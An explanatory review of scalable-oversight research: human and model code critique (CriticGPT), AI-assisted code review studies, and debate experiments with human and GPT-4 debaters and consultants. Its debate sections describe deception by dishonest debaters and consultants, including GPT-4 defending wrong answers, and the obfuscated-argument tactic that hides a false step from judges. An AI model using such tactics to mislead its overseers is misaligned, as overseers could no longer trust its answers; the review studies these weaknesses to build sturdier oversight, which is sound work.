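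At ICML 2026, authors required reviewers to work without language models on 29.4% of main-track papers, even though any of those authors who also reviewed had to accept the same rule. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of the other papers and reviewers either to this ban or to a policy that allowed models to help with understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not with criticism. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and the people overseeing the process rated them slightly higher. Scores and acceptance rates were almost the same under both policies. This resembles the ICLR result, but 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, which would make any difference between the policies harder to detect.

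## A person writes the critique, with or without a model's draft

At ICLR, models commented on reviews that people had already written. McAleese and colleagues reversed the order: CriticGPT drafted a critique of some code, and a contractor turned the draft into a final version. They compared these teams with contractors and CriticGPT each working alone. All the models were from the GPT-4 generation, so people might fare differently against current ones.

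### Three challengers

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique and could run the code or consult manuals. They could also decline a task, and did so 4% of the time, usually because the request was broken or not in English. In the team condition, the contractor's form already contained CriticGPT's comments.

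Other contractors from the same pool rated the critiques on the same seven-point scale as in the tampering work, without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers then compared scores within each set of four critiques of the same code, which reduces the effect of some raters being stricter than others. The critique with the higher score for overall quality won each comparison, and a tie counted as half a win.

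On ChatGPT's own bugs, the teams' critiques beat the contractors' in 60.4% of comparisons, close to the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. Each figure has a margin of more than two percentage points, so there is no sign that the contractors' editing improved CriticGPT's drafts overall. The 63% figure in OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT instead measures how often raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT.

The ratings of particular qualities differed more. Contractors alone made the fewest spurious claims, far fewer than either model, followed by the teams, CriticGPT and ChatGPT. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The person therefore improved the critic's *precision* (the share of its claims that are real faults) but not its *recall* (the share of real faults that it finds).

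The comprehensiveness ratings depend on what the raters noticed. They saw a description of one known bug in each piece of code but had to judge for themselves whether a critique had left out anything else. If the whole pool of contractors tended to overlook some kind of fault, a critique could omit it and still get a high rating.

### What people did with the draft

Contractors often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded a comment or added one. This fits the ratings, because deleting comments can remove spurious claims, but a team has to add to the draft to point out more faults.

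McAleese and colleagues read some of the contractors' unaided critiques to find out why these had caught fewer planted bugs than the models' critiques. They give three explanations, starting with the most important: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and some of the bugs were very hard to find.

A contractor who stops after two well-founded comments will miss more faults and invent fewer than a model that makes four or five comments. The contractors' poor results may be partly due to this choice rather than a lack of skill. A model's draft can help such a contractor by suggesting more possible faults to consider.

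A model's draft can less easily make up for knowledge the contractor lacks. In its critique of the file-opening function, CriticGPT found the flaw in the path check but exaggerated two other problems. One was that the function could only read files, which most programmers could see was minor. In a critique of some encryption code, CriticGPT warned about the name the code used to import a library and about an authentication tag the code never checked. McAleese and colleagues note that this critique contains at least one invented bug. A contractor would need to know the library, or look it up, to decide which warning to delete.

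### Choosing between a short critique and a long one

CriticGPT's search procedure builds 28 candidate critiques in rounds. It first forces the critic to start a comment by quoting part of the answer, and samples four versions. It then keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to continue with another quotation, and samples four continuations of each. Three of these continuation rounds bring the total to 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. The procedure selects the candidate with the highest reward score plus λ times the number of highlighted passages, where λ is the length modifier.

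Suppose the search produces three critiques of the file-opening function. These are invented examples:

- Critique A has one comment, about the look-alike directory.
- Critique B has three comments. It adds the symbolic link, which is a real flaw, and complains that the function never closes the file, which is spurious.
- Critique C has six comments. It adds another real flaw, that someone could replace the file with a link between the check and the opening, and two more spurious complaints.

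The reward model gives A the highest score because it is accurate and concise. The table shows how the modifier changes the winner.

| Critique | Real flaws | Spurious claims | Reward score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.3 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | **2.1** | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | **2.5** | 3.1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | **3.4** |

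The modifier rewards every highlighted passage equally, whether or not the comment on it is true. Only the reward score discourages spurious comments, and a large enough modifier outweighs it. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, at which CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlighted passages. Comprehensiveness and spurious claims rose together across these settings.

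The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive. But even its shortest critiques had about four highlighted passages, and it never reached CriticGPT's lower rates of spurious claims, so search alone did not match what CriticGPT's training made possible.

The teams did better than any point on the model-only curve. In the example, a contractor who deletes the three spurious comments from critique C is left with a critique that identifies three real flaws and has no spurious comments. None of the three candidates offers that combination, and changing the modifier only changes which one is selected. The contractor can judge each comment separately, while the search can only select whole critiques.

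This depends on the contractor deleting the right comments. A contractor who thinks nobody would replace the file at just the right moment might also delete the comment about that flaw, so the critique would name only two real flaws. It would still be more precise than C, but less comprehensive. Such mistakes could offset the extra flaws that contractors point out, which would help explain why the teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT.

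McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance is best for training. To find out, they would have to train a separate model on the human ratings collected at each setting, which would be too expensive. For code review in everyday use, Trębacz and colleagues propose that a comment is worth making when the probability that it is correct, times the cost it would save, exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm.

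For example, suppose checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm does damage worth another hour. A warning about a bug that would waste ten hours is worth making if it has more than an 18% chance of being correct. If the bug would waste only two hours, the chance has to be above 67%. A good reviewer should therefore report a doubtful bug if it would be serious but not if it would be minor. CriticGPT's modifier distinguishes between serious and minor bugs only through the reward score.

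Trębacz and colleagues use written instructions to set the balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. The instructions range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible. They aim for high precision when the reviewer works with programmers, who will stop using a tool that wastes their time. When the reviewer scores a model's code during training, they accept more false alarms to catch more errors. Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes a similar choice in GitHub's benchmark for AI reviewers, where users can decide how much finding faults and avoiding false alarms each count toward the ranking.

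### A draft can narrow the search

A draft may also affect how long reviewers take and where they look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. They planted 48 problems in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. They asked each developer to review one program unaided, one with a draft review by GPT-4 and one with a draft that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last draft themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers it was automatically generated. They wanted to see how people would use a tool that found every important problem.

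| Result | Unaided | GPT-4 draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, and neither draft appeared to save time. Developers had to read even a correct draft and check its claims against the code.

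Developers with a GPT-4 draft found no more of the planted problems than developers without one, although the drafts already contained 42% of the problems on average. If developers with a draft had included those problems and found half of the rest, they would have found about 71% (42% plus half of 58%). That estimate assumes the missing problems were no harder to find than the others, which may be wrong. But developers with a draft also tended to comment on the lines it mentioned. Together, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without a draft.

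Tufano and colleagues' developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported, whereas OpenAI's contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments. The contractors may have been stricter because they came from the pool that rated critiques, under instructions to favour those without nitpicks. Many of the problems that the developers kept were minor. When two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, the planted problems averaged 2.2 and the additional ones from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. GPT-4 also missed a serious bug in a function that was supposed to convert numbers to base 16 but used base 8.

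Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before they see the model's review. This would not save time, but it would make reviewers more likely to look at code the model had ignored. The advice may not suit a contractor who would make only one or two comments without the model's help. The two experiments also measured different things. McAleese and colleagues' raters judged whole critiques of short answers, while Tufano and colleagues counted specific problems in longer programs.

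### How much a person adds to a stronger reviewer

Models have become much better at code review since these experiments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 past code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that a person had later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the projects accepted the changes, and had missed the other half, which somebody found afterwards.

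The best model, Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the 50% that people had caught plus 64.2% of the other 50%.

On this calculation, the human reviewers add about 10 percentage points to what the model finds alone. They add about 20 points to what Claude Opus 4.6 finds, which Yang and colleagues treat as the leading model five months earlier. The human reviews are the same in both cases, so the value they added fell by about half as the model improved. The 50% figure for human reviewers comes from how the researchers built the test, and a different mix of bugs would change these numbers.

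The pooled figure also assumes that people would find the same bugs while working with the model. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to doubt this when reviewers see the model's comments first. The test counts only the known bugs a reviewer finds and does not penalise spurious claims, so it cannot show whether a person would make the model's review more precise.

Human reviewers also tended to be better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while models tended to be better at finding severe bugs. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both said what it was supposed to do, and the models treated that as evidence that it worked.

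The models performed up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases belonging to a company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required reading other files, knowing the project or running the code. A person who has worked on a project for years is most likely to help with bugs like these.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives a more extreme example from reviews of files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and a model had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the model had missed. The models often commented on formatting, while people more often noticed that an instruction was missing, out of date or unnecessary. When the researchers gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full project, the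 best reproduced only 3.9% of 1,912 human concerns. The scoring was strict, and a model could have raised other valid concerns, but a person who only deleted comments from its draft would have missed nearly all of the concerns that human reviewers raised.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. An agent can consult the full file, the tests and the history of each function, then fix a problem and check the fix, at any hour. These are real advantages, but agents do not always use them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, only about 8% of the agents' steps ran code. The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most failures came from misunderstanding code they had opened.

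Human reviewers also miss a lot. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, ran OpenAI's Codex on old code changes that had passed code review and then contributed to incidents. According to OpenAI, the engineers responsible said Codex's feedback would have made a difference in about 22% of the incidents examined. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they judged the feedback, and OpenAI sells Codex, but the result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that models catch many bugs that human reviewers miss.

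### Whether people still add precision

None of these newer studies repeats the comparison of a person, a model and a team, so they cannot show how much precision a person adds to a current model's review. Indirect evidence suggests that people can still remove some bad comments, but models now do much of this filtering themselves.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with people's comments on the same changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues people had raised, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. A person using its reviews as drafts would have to recognise and delete the rest of those additional issues.

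Programmers also seem to reject many of the models' comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, with data up to November 2025. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. They may have rejected some correct suggestions, since a program is easier to ignore than a colleague. Between 85% and 87% of agent-started conversations ended after the agent's first comment.

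OpenAI's reviewer seems to do better. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments. The figures measure different things, because an author can respond to a comment without adopting the reviewer's exact code. Still, OpenAI trained its reviewer to avoid unimportant comments, and human evaluators found that this training reduced the number of incorrect comments.

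GitHub's code review tool has models filter each other's comments, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The cheapest version runs four AI reviewers and publishes only the problems that enough of them report. A more expensive version runs three reviewers and has another model check their findings. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled this, which was a reason to drop the warning. A contractor editing a draft critique in 2024 might have made the same check.

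In the version with three reviewers, 75% of published comments pointed to real issues. It left just over one comment per review on average, so a person would have little to delete. However, voting can also remove a comment about a real bug because only one model noticed it. A person who knows the code might have kept that comment.

Many programmers still do this filtering informally. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 56% of surveyed developers said they dismissed or flagged inaccurate AI comments, and 51% said they endorsed accurate ones, partly to keep code authors from getting frustrated with the AI reviewer. But OpenAI describes a project in which agents do almost all of the reviewing and human review is optional.

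The remaining comments may be hard for a person to judge. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She had sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour of investigation that it was right. Someone who spent less time on it would have deleted a comment about a real bug.

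Checking claims can also take much longer than producing them. In the security company Forescout's study of networking software, which Help Net Security also reports, automated analysis produced 312 possible vulnerabilities in about 10 hours. Researchers then spent about 80 hours validating them, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate, and confirmed 99. Their work greatly improved precision, since it filtered out about two-thirds of the candidates.

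## A person argues one side of a debate

In most debate experiments, one debater has to defend the wrong answer, whereas a reviewer who edits a critique is trying to make it more accurate. Michael and colleagues had people argue both sides and compared them with GPT-4 debating under the same rules.

### Debating a story the judge cannot read

Nineteen people took part. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, all with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The participants served as both debaters and judges, but nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

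The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers used science-fiction stories that take about half an hour to read. Because the stories are fictional, general knowledge hardly helps the judge. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that all readers with unlimited time got right. They left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. Each debate was between the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor.

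The judge begins by giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and debaters then take turns until the judge decides to stop. On each turn, the judge can ask questions and revise the probabilities, which the debaters can see. A speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marks as genuine. One round can therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. A consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so the judge receives the same amount of text per round in both protocols.

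### How the judge scores points

The judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gives to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops immediately gets −1.

Suppose a judge continues twice and finishes with 80% on the right answer. Since log₂(0.8) is about −0.32, the score is −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. If the judge had instead put 80% on the wrong answer, the right one would have 20%, and the score would be −2.32 − 0.10 = −2.42. Because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

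The other term subtracts 0.05 for each round, which discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story. For a judge whose probabilities are accurate, going from 90% to 92% confidence raises the expected score before this penalty from about −0.47 to −0.40, which slightly more than offsets the penalty for one more round. The penalty doesn't apply to debaters, because a debater who expected to lose could otherwise reduce it by losing quickly.

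### Four conditions

The judges were people in all four conditions. In the table, information per round is the average change in log₂ of the probability that judges assigned to the right answer, so a change from 50% to 100% is one bit.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round | Information per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
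| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge did better than someone who answered 50% and stopped immediately. Human debates were also clearly the shortest. Judges saw 3.5% of the story in an average human debate, compared with 5.8% in a human consultancy, so they didn't do better by reading more of it. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent fails to refute it, while a consultant has to support everything with quotations.

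The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker. The difference between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, and with so few sessions, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. The researchers had expected this difference, but they did not adjust for comparing several conditions. GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from those of either human condition.

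Human consultancy did worst because people were good at lying. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant told the truth. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges did better when it lied. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied clumsily enough for judges to notice, but that when it was honest, judges could never be sure it wasn't lying.

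GPT-4 was also a poor debater. About 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people, and judges thought it engaged less with its opponent's arguments. Its training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at lying, and the researchers did not put much effort into its instructions. These results apply to one model from 2023, and a current model might deceive judges much more often.

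Michael and colleagues infer that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Their comparison of people with a single model is limited evidence for this, since people and the model differ in more than skill. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested the idea by training models to win debates, and judge accuracy rose as the debaters got stronger. But when each model gave only one speech, accuracy also rose with the skill of consultants, the opposite of what Michael and colleagues would predict.

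The same experiment included a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads one speech for each answer and the speakers never reply to each other. With only one speech per side, this looks exactly like a debate to the judge, but judges were more accurate with speeches by models trained to debate than with those by models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent seems to make a model's arguments more useful even when the opponent cannot rebut them.

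### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues classified the mistakes in the human sessions, often putting a mistake in more than one category. Each protocol had only about 25 wrong judgements, so a category with half the mistakes contains about a dozen cases.

In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. Some judges did get it through careful questioning, such as asking for longer versions of particular quotations or for evidence against the other answer. A debate judge depends less on asking the right question, because the opposing debater can quote the missing passage.

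However, opponents often failed to do this. In 46% of the wrong debates, the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 21% a debater did not respond to the other side's argument. Judges also made mistakes. They missed a clear argument by the honest side in 38% of the wrong debates, and they ended 25% after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. They ended another 8% as soon as they switched sides, so the debaters could not respond to their new reasoning.

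The researchers think better debaters and stricter rules could prevent many of these mistakes. For example, a judge might have to wait one more round after changing their mind. Two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, which suggests that careful judging helps, although both belonged to the research team. Dishonest debaters could also improve, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have missed effective dishonest strategies.

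Some mistakes came from flaws in the questions. The researchers estimate, based on the debaters' opinions of the official answers, that even a perfect judge would have been marked right only about 92.5% of the time. The judges' overconfidence is a more serious problem for oversight. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time, so a supervisor who accepted every such verdict would accept a wrong answer 12% of the time.

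### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers did not collect data for all four conditions at the same time. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed the consultancy protocol only in June and added GPT-4 to their software in July. The participants also changed during the study, which ended in August. Many participants had considerable practice with human debates before they started judging consultancies, which may have made debate look better than it would have with equal practice at both.

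To check whether differences between judges could explain the result, Michael and colleagues adjusted for who judged each session. The difference between human debate and human consultancy was still significant, but barely (p = 0.0487). The adjustment accounts for the possibility that better judges happened to judge more debates, but not for judges improving over the months.

The experiment was also labor-intensive. The researchers estimated that each human debate took roughly two person-hours, so the 154 debates took about 300 person-hours. The work took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. Experiments with model debaters and weaker model judges avoid most of this work, but they cannot show how people respond to skilled human deception.

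In every debate, the two debaters were either both people or both GPT-4, so the results don't show what would happen if a person replaced one of two model debaters. The person might expose a model's lie better than another model would, or might lose because the model can search the text faster. The person's assigned side would also matter, since a skilled human liar facing a weak honest model could make the judge less accurate.

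### Human-written arguments that did not help

The same research group had already tried simpler forms of debate on QuALITY questions, without success. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each writer read the story, argued for the assigned answer in up to 500 characters and selected one to three supporting quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

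The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations selected for both answers, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Judges who saw the quotations were more accurate than those who saw only the story. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further, and the group that saw quotations without arguments was the most accurate. A quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

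The writers had not responded to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues next added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired professional writers to attack the existing arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the 16 most accurate of 32 candidates, and gave them up to five minutes for each decision. Judges could decline to answer, and the rewards were first set so that answering paid off for a judge who was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

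| Answering pays off at | Judge saw | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Story, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Story, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poor writing does not seem to explain this result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7, with higher scores for those defending the right answer.

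Michael and colleagues offer several explanations for their better result. Their debaters had to expect another round, so a false claim was riskier. Their judges could ask questions, and they had to pay attention to the debaters because they could not look at the story themselves. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which mattered.

Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has relevant quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposing experts are better than one unreliable expert. Michael and colleagues never showed judges both sides' quotations without the speeches, so some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from having two people with opposite aims choose the evidence, rather than from their arguments about it.

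### People against teams of models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, had people debate Agent4Debate, a system that uses four copies of a language model with different jobs. A searcher collects information, an analyser plans the argument, a writer drafts the speech and a reviewer criticises the draft until it meets the reviewer's standard. The system therefore has its own generator and challenger, and the human opponent challenges only the finished speech.

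Ten people with two to four years of debate-team training debated an opponent they knew was an AI system. They had two days to prepare for each motion. The motions came from major Chinese-language competitions and concerned facts, policies or values. Each debate had opening arguments, rebuttals and closing statements. The human debaters read the system's speeches as text and gave their own aloud, and software transcribed what they said.

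Three experienced competition judges voted on each debate, and an automatic judge built on GPT-4o mini produced three verdicts. A win was worth one point and a tie half a point, so the two sides shared three points per debate under each method. Over 30 debates, the agents averaged 1.78 points and the people 1.22 under the human judges, compared with 2.58 and 0.42 under the automatic judge.

The automatic judge probably underrated the human debaters. It rewarded cited sources and polished language, which spoken arguments often lack, and errors in the transcripts made this worse. Across all 200 debates in the study, most of them between models, it also agreed with the human judges less often than they agreed with each other. A pipeline that used such a judge to compare a person's argument with a model's could favor the model's for reasons that have little to do with which argument is right.

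Even the human judges' preference for the agents is based on few debates. The 30 contests included versions of the system built on seven models, about four debates per model. The people came fourth out of ten in a ranking based on the human judges' votes in all 200 debates, behind the versions that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024, and stronger ones could do better against the same people.

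Zhang and colleagues also used the automatic judge to test which parts of the system helped. The complete system won an average of 2.12 of the three points in debates against a version without the searcher, and 1.93 against a version without the reviewer. Criticising drafts before delivering them seems to have helped, but less than access to outside information did.

These contests measured who was more persuasive, not whether the judge reached the truth. Many of the motions have no agreed answer, and the judges assumed that both sides had an equal burden of proof. A model that beats people in such contests might improve oversight when it defends the truth and weaken it when it doesn't. Testing this would require the same mixed debates on questions with known answers, with the person arguing the honest side in some and the dishonest side in others.

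### False arguments too long to refute

People who are good at defending false answers are useful for testing whether a protocol can resist them. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran such tests with short, counterintuitive physics questions, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

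Ordinary written debates did not work reliably, even with intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored difficult questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The researchers therefore made both sides divide their arguments into short claims and had each new round focus on one disputed claim.

Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording by making an ambiguous claim early on and later giving it whatever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from when they made the claim. The copy doesn't know what happened afterward, so a debater who keeps changing the meaning is likely to give inconsistent answers. Models are easy to copy, but for human debaters the team devised substitutes, such as having two people play each side.

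These rules helped with evasion and ambiguity, but debaters could still defend false answers with obfuscated arguments, as Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update*. In such an argument, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the assigned answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The claim must sound like one an honest debater would make. The debater then keeps adding claims of the same kind, each supporting the last, until neither side knows where the mistake is.

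Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If the honest debater can only guess which one, challenging one step has a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake, and challenging 100 different steps has only a 10% chance.

Barnes and Christiano give a simpler example using RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X, and concludes that it has no prime factors at all. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without factoring the number. A judge might spot the trick in this example, because factoring is well known to be difficult. Barnes and Christiano found the arguments about physics much harder to tell from honest ones.

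The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. A dishonest debater can respond to a correct 1,000-step proof by saying that it probably contains a mistake. Whether a long argument is flawed or correct, one side says that it is sound, the other says that it isn't, and almost any step the judge checks is correct. In some of the honest physics arguments, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

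Michael and colleagues did not find that obfuscated arguments were a significant problem. Their debaters could quote the story, their judges could ask questions, and a short passage was often enough to refute a false claim. A dishonest debater has more places to hide a mistake when a question depends on a long chain of reasoning.

### Changing who has to find the mistake

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains one response, called doubly-efficient debate. One model writes out every step of its work, including predictions of any human judgements the task requires. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for instance, it would predict whether a person would find clear flaws in each study's methods. The opponent identifies one wrong step, and a person checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computing power than the task itself, even if the dishonest side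 uses far more.

The disadvantage is that someone has to write out all the steps in a form that people can judge. A model may reach its answer by shortcuts it learned from enormous amounts of data, and the full explanation could be too long to produce. Expanding only the disputed steps would save work, but then the obfuscation problem returns, because both sides may be unable to tell which unexpanded step is false.

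*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task from finding a false claim to estimating probabilities. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins, so a prover cannot win just by hiding a mistake from everyone.

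If a conclusion requires 100 claims to be true and the estimator gives each a 99% probability, the 1% doubts could add up to certainty that one of the claims is false. To win, the prover would have to show that some of these estimates are wrong, which is difficult if the prover doesn't know where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover can do well against it on average.

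But an honest prover with the same kind of argument can lose too. The protocol works for honest provers only when they can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. To argue that a piece of software is correct, for example, the prover might provide many overlapping tests, so that the code would probably still be correct even if a few tests were unreliable. The researchers accept that the protocol will reject some true answers, because it can't distinguish true and false arguments that are unstable. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which they have since corrected.

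*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater divides a claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. The opponent can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to a few mistakes, and the first debater loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise, the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

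Suppose both sides agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers on a subject support it. The first debater lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If no more than half actually do, at least one-sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed. An opponent who picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a falsely listed one, without knowing in advance which they are. If the debater instead lists 50 out of 99 papers, a single false listing could change the result, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

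Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debaters divide claims d times and the sensitivity is at most ρ each time, one debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer. With ρ = 4 and three divisions, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates give at least a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every final claim would be far more work, since dividing each claim into 99 smaller ones three times produces 970,299 of them.

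The guarantee applies to each question, not just on average. Each side's honest strategy also works whatever the other side does, whereas in the earlier protocol the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. A better method would have to relax that assumption, for example by using information about how people make their judgements.

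The proofs do not establish how often true answers to important questions have stable arguments. Many of the honest arguments in the physics debates depended on a large number of claims all being true, so they would probably have failed the new protocols' requirements. The debaters might have found more stable arguments if the rules had rewarded using several independent pieces of evidence, and new debates between people could test this.

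## A person criticises the models' own criticism

In a debate, one side has to defend the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues tested a cooperative alternative, in which every critic tries to find the right answer and reads what earlier critics wrote. Models can write the answers and the first critiques, and a person can then criticise the critiques.

Wen and colleagues hypothesise that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the answer directly. Someone who reviews a long mathematical proof has to look for the step that might be wrong, while someone who checks that review already knows which steps to examine. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments without going through every detail. They also expect each further level of critique to be easier still.

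### How the chain works

A response to a question Q consists of written reasoning T and an answer A:

R(Q) → (T⁰, A⁰)

A first-order critic reads the question and two responses, then gives new reasoning and an answer:

C¹(Q, R₁, R₂) → (T¹, A¹)

A second-order critic also reads two first-order critiques:

C²(Q, R₁, R₂, C¹₁, C¹₂) → (T², A²)

A third-order critic reads all of this and two second-order critiques. Critics can agree with both, one or neither of the people they are evaluating. Because every critic answers the original question, the researchers can compare the levels by how often the answers are correct.

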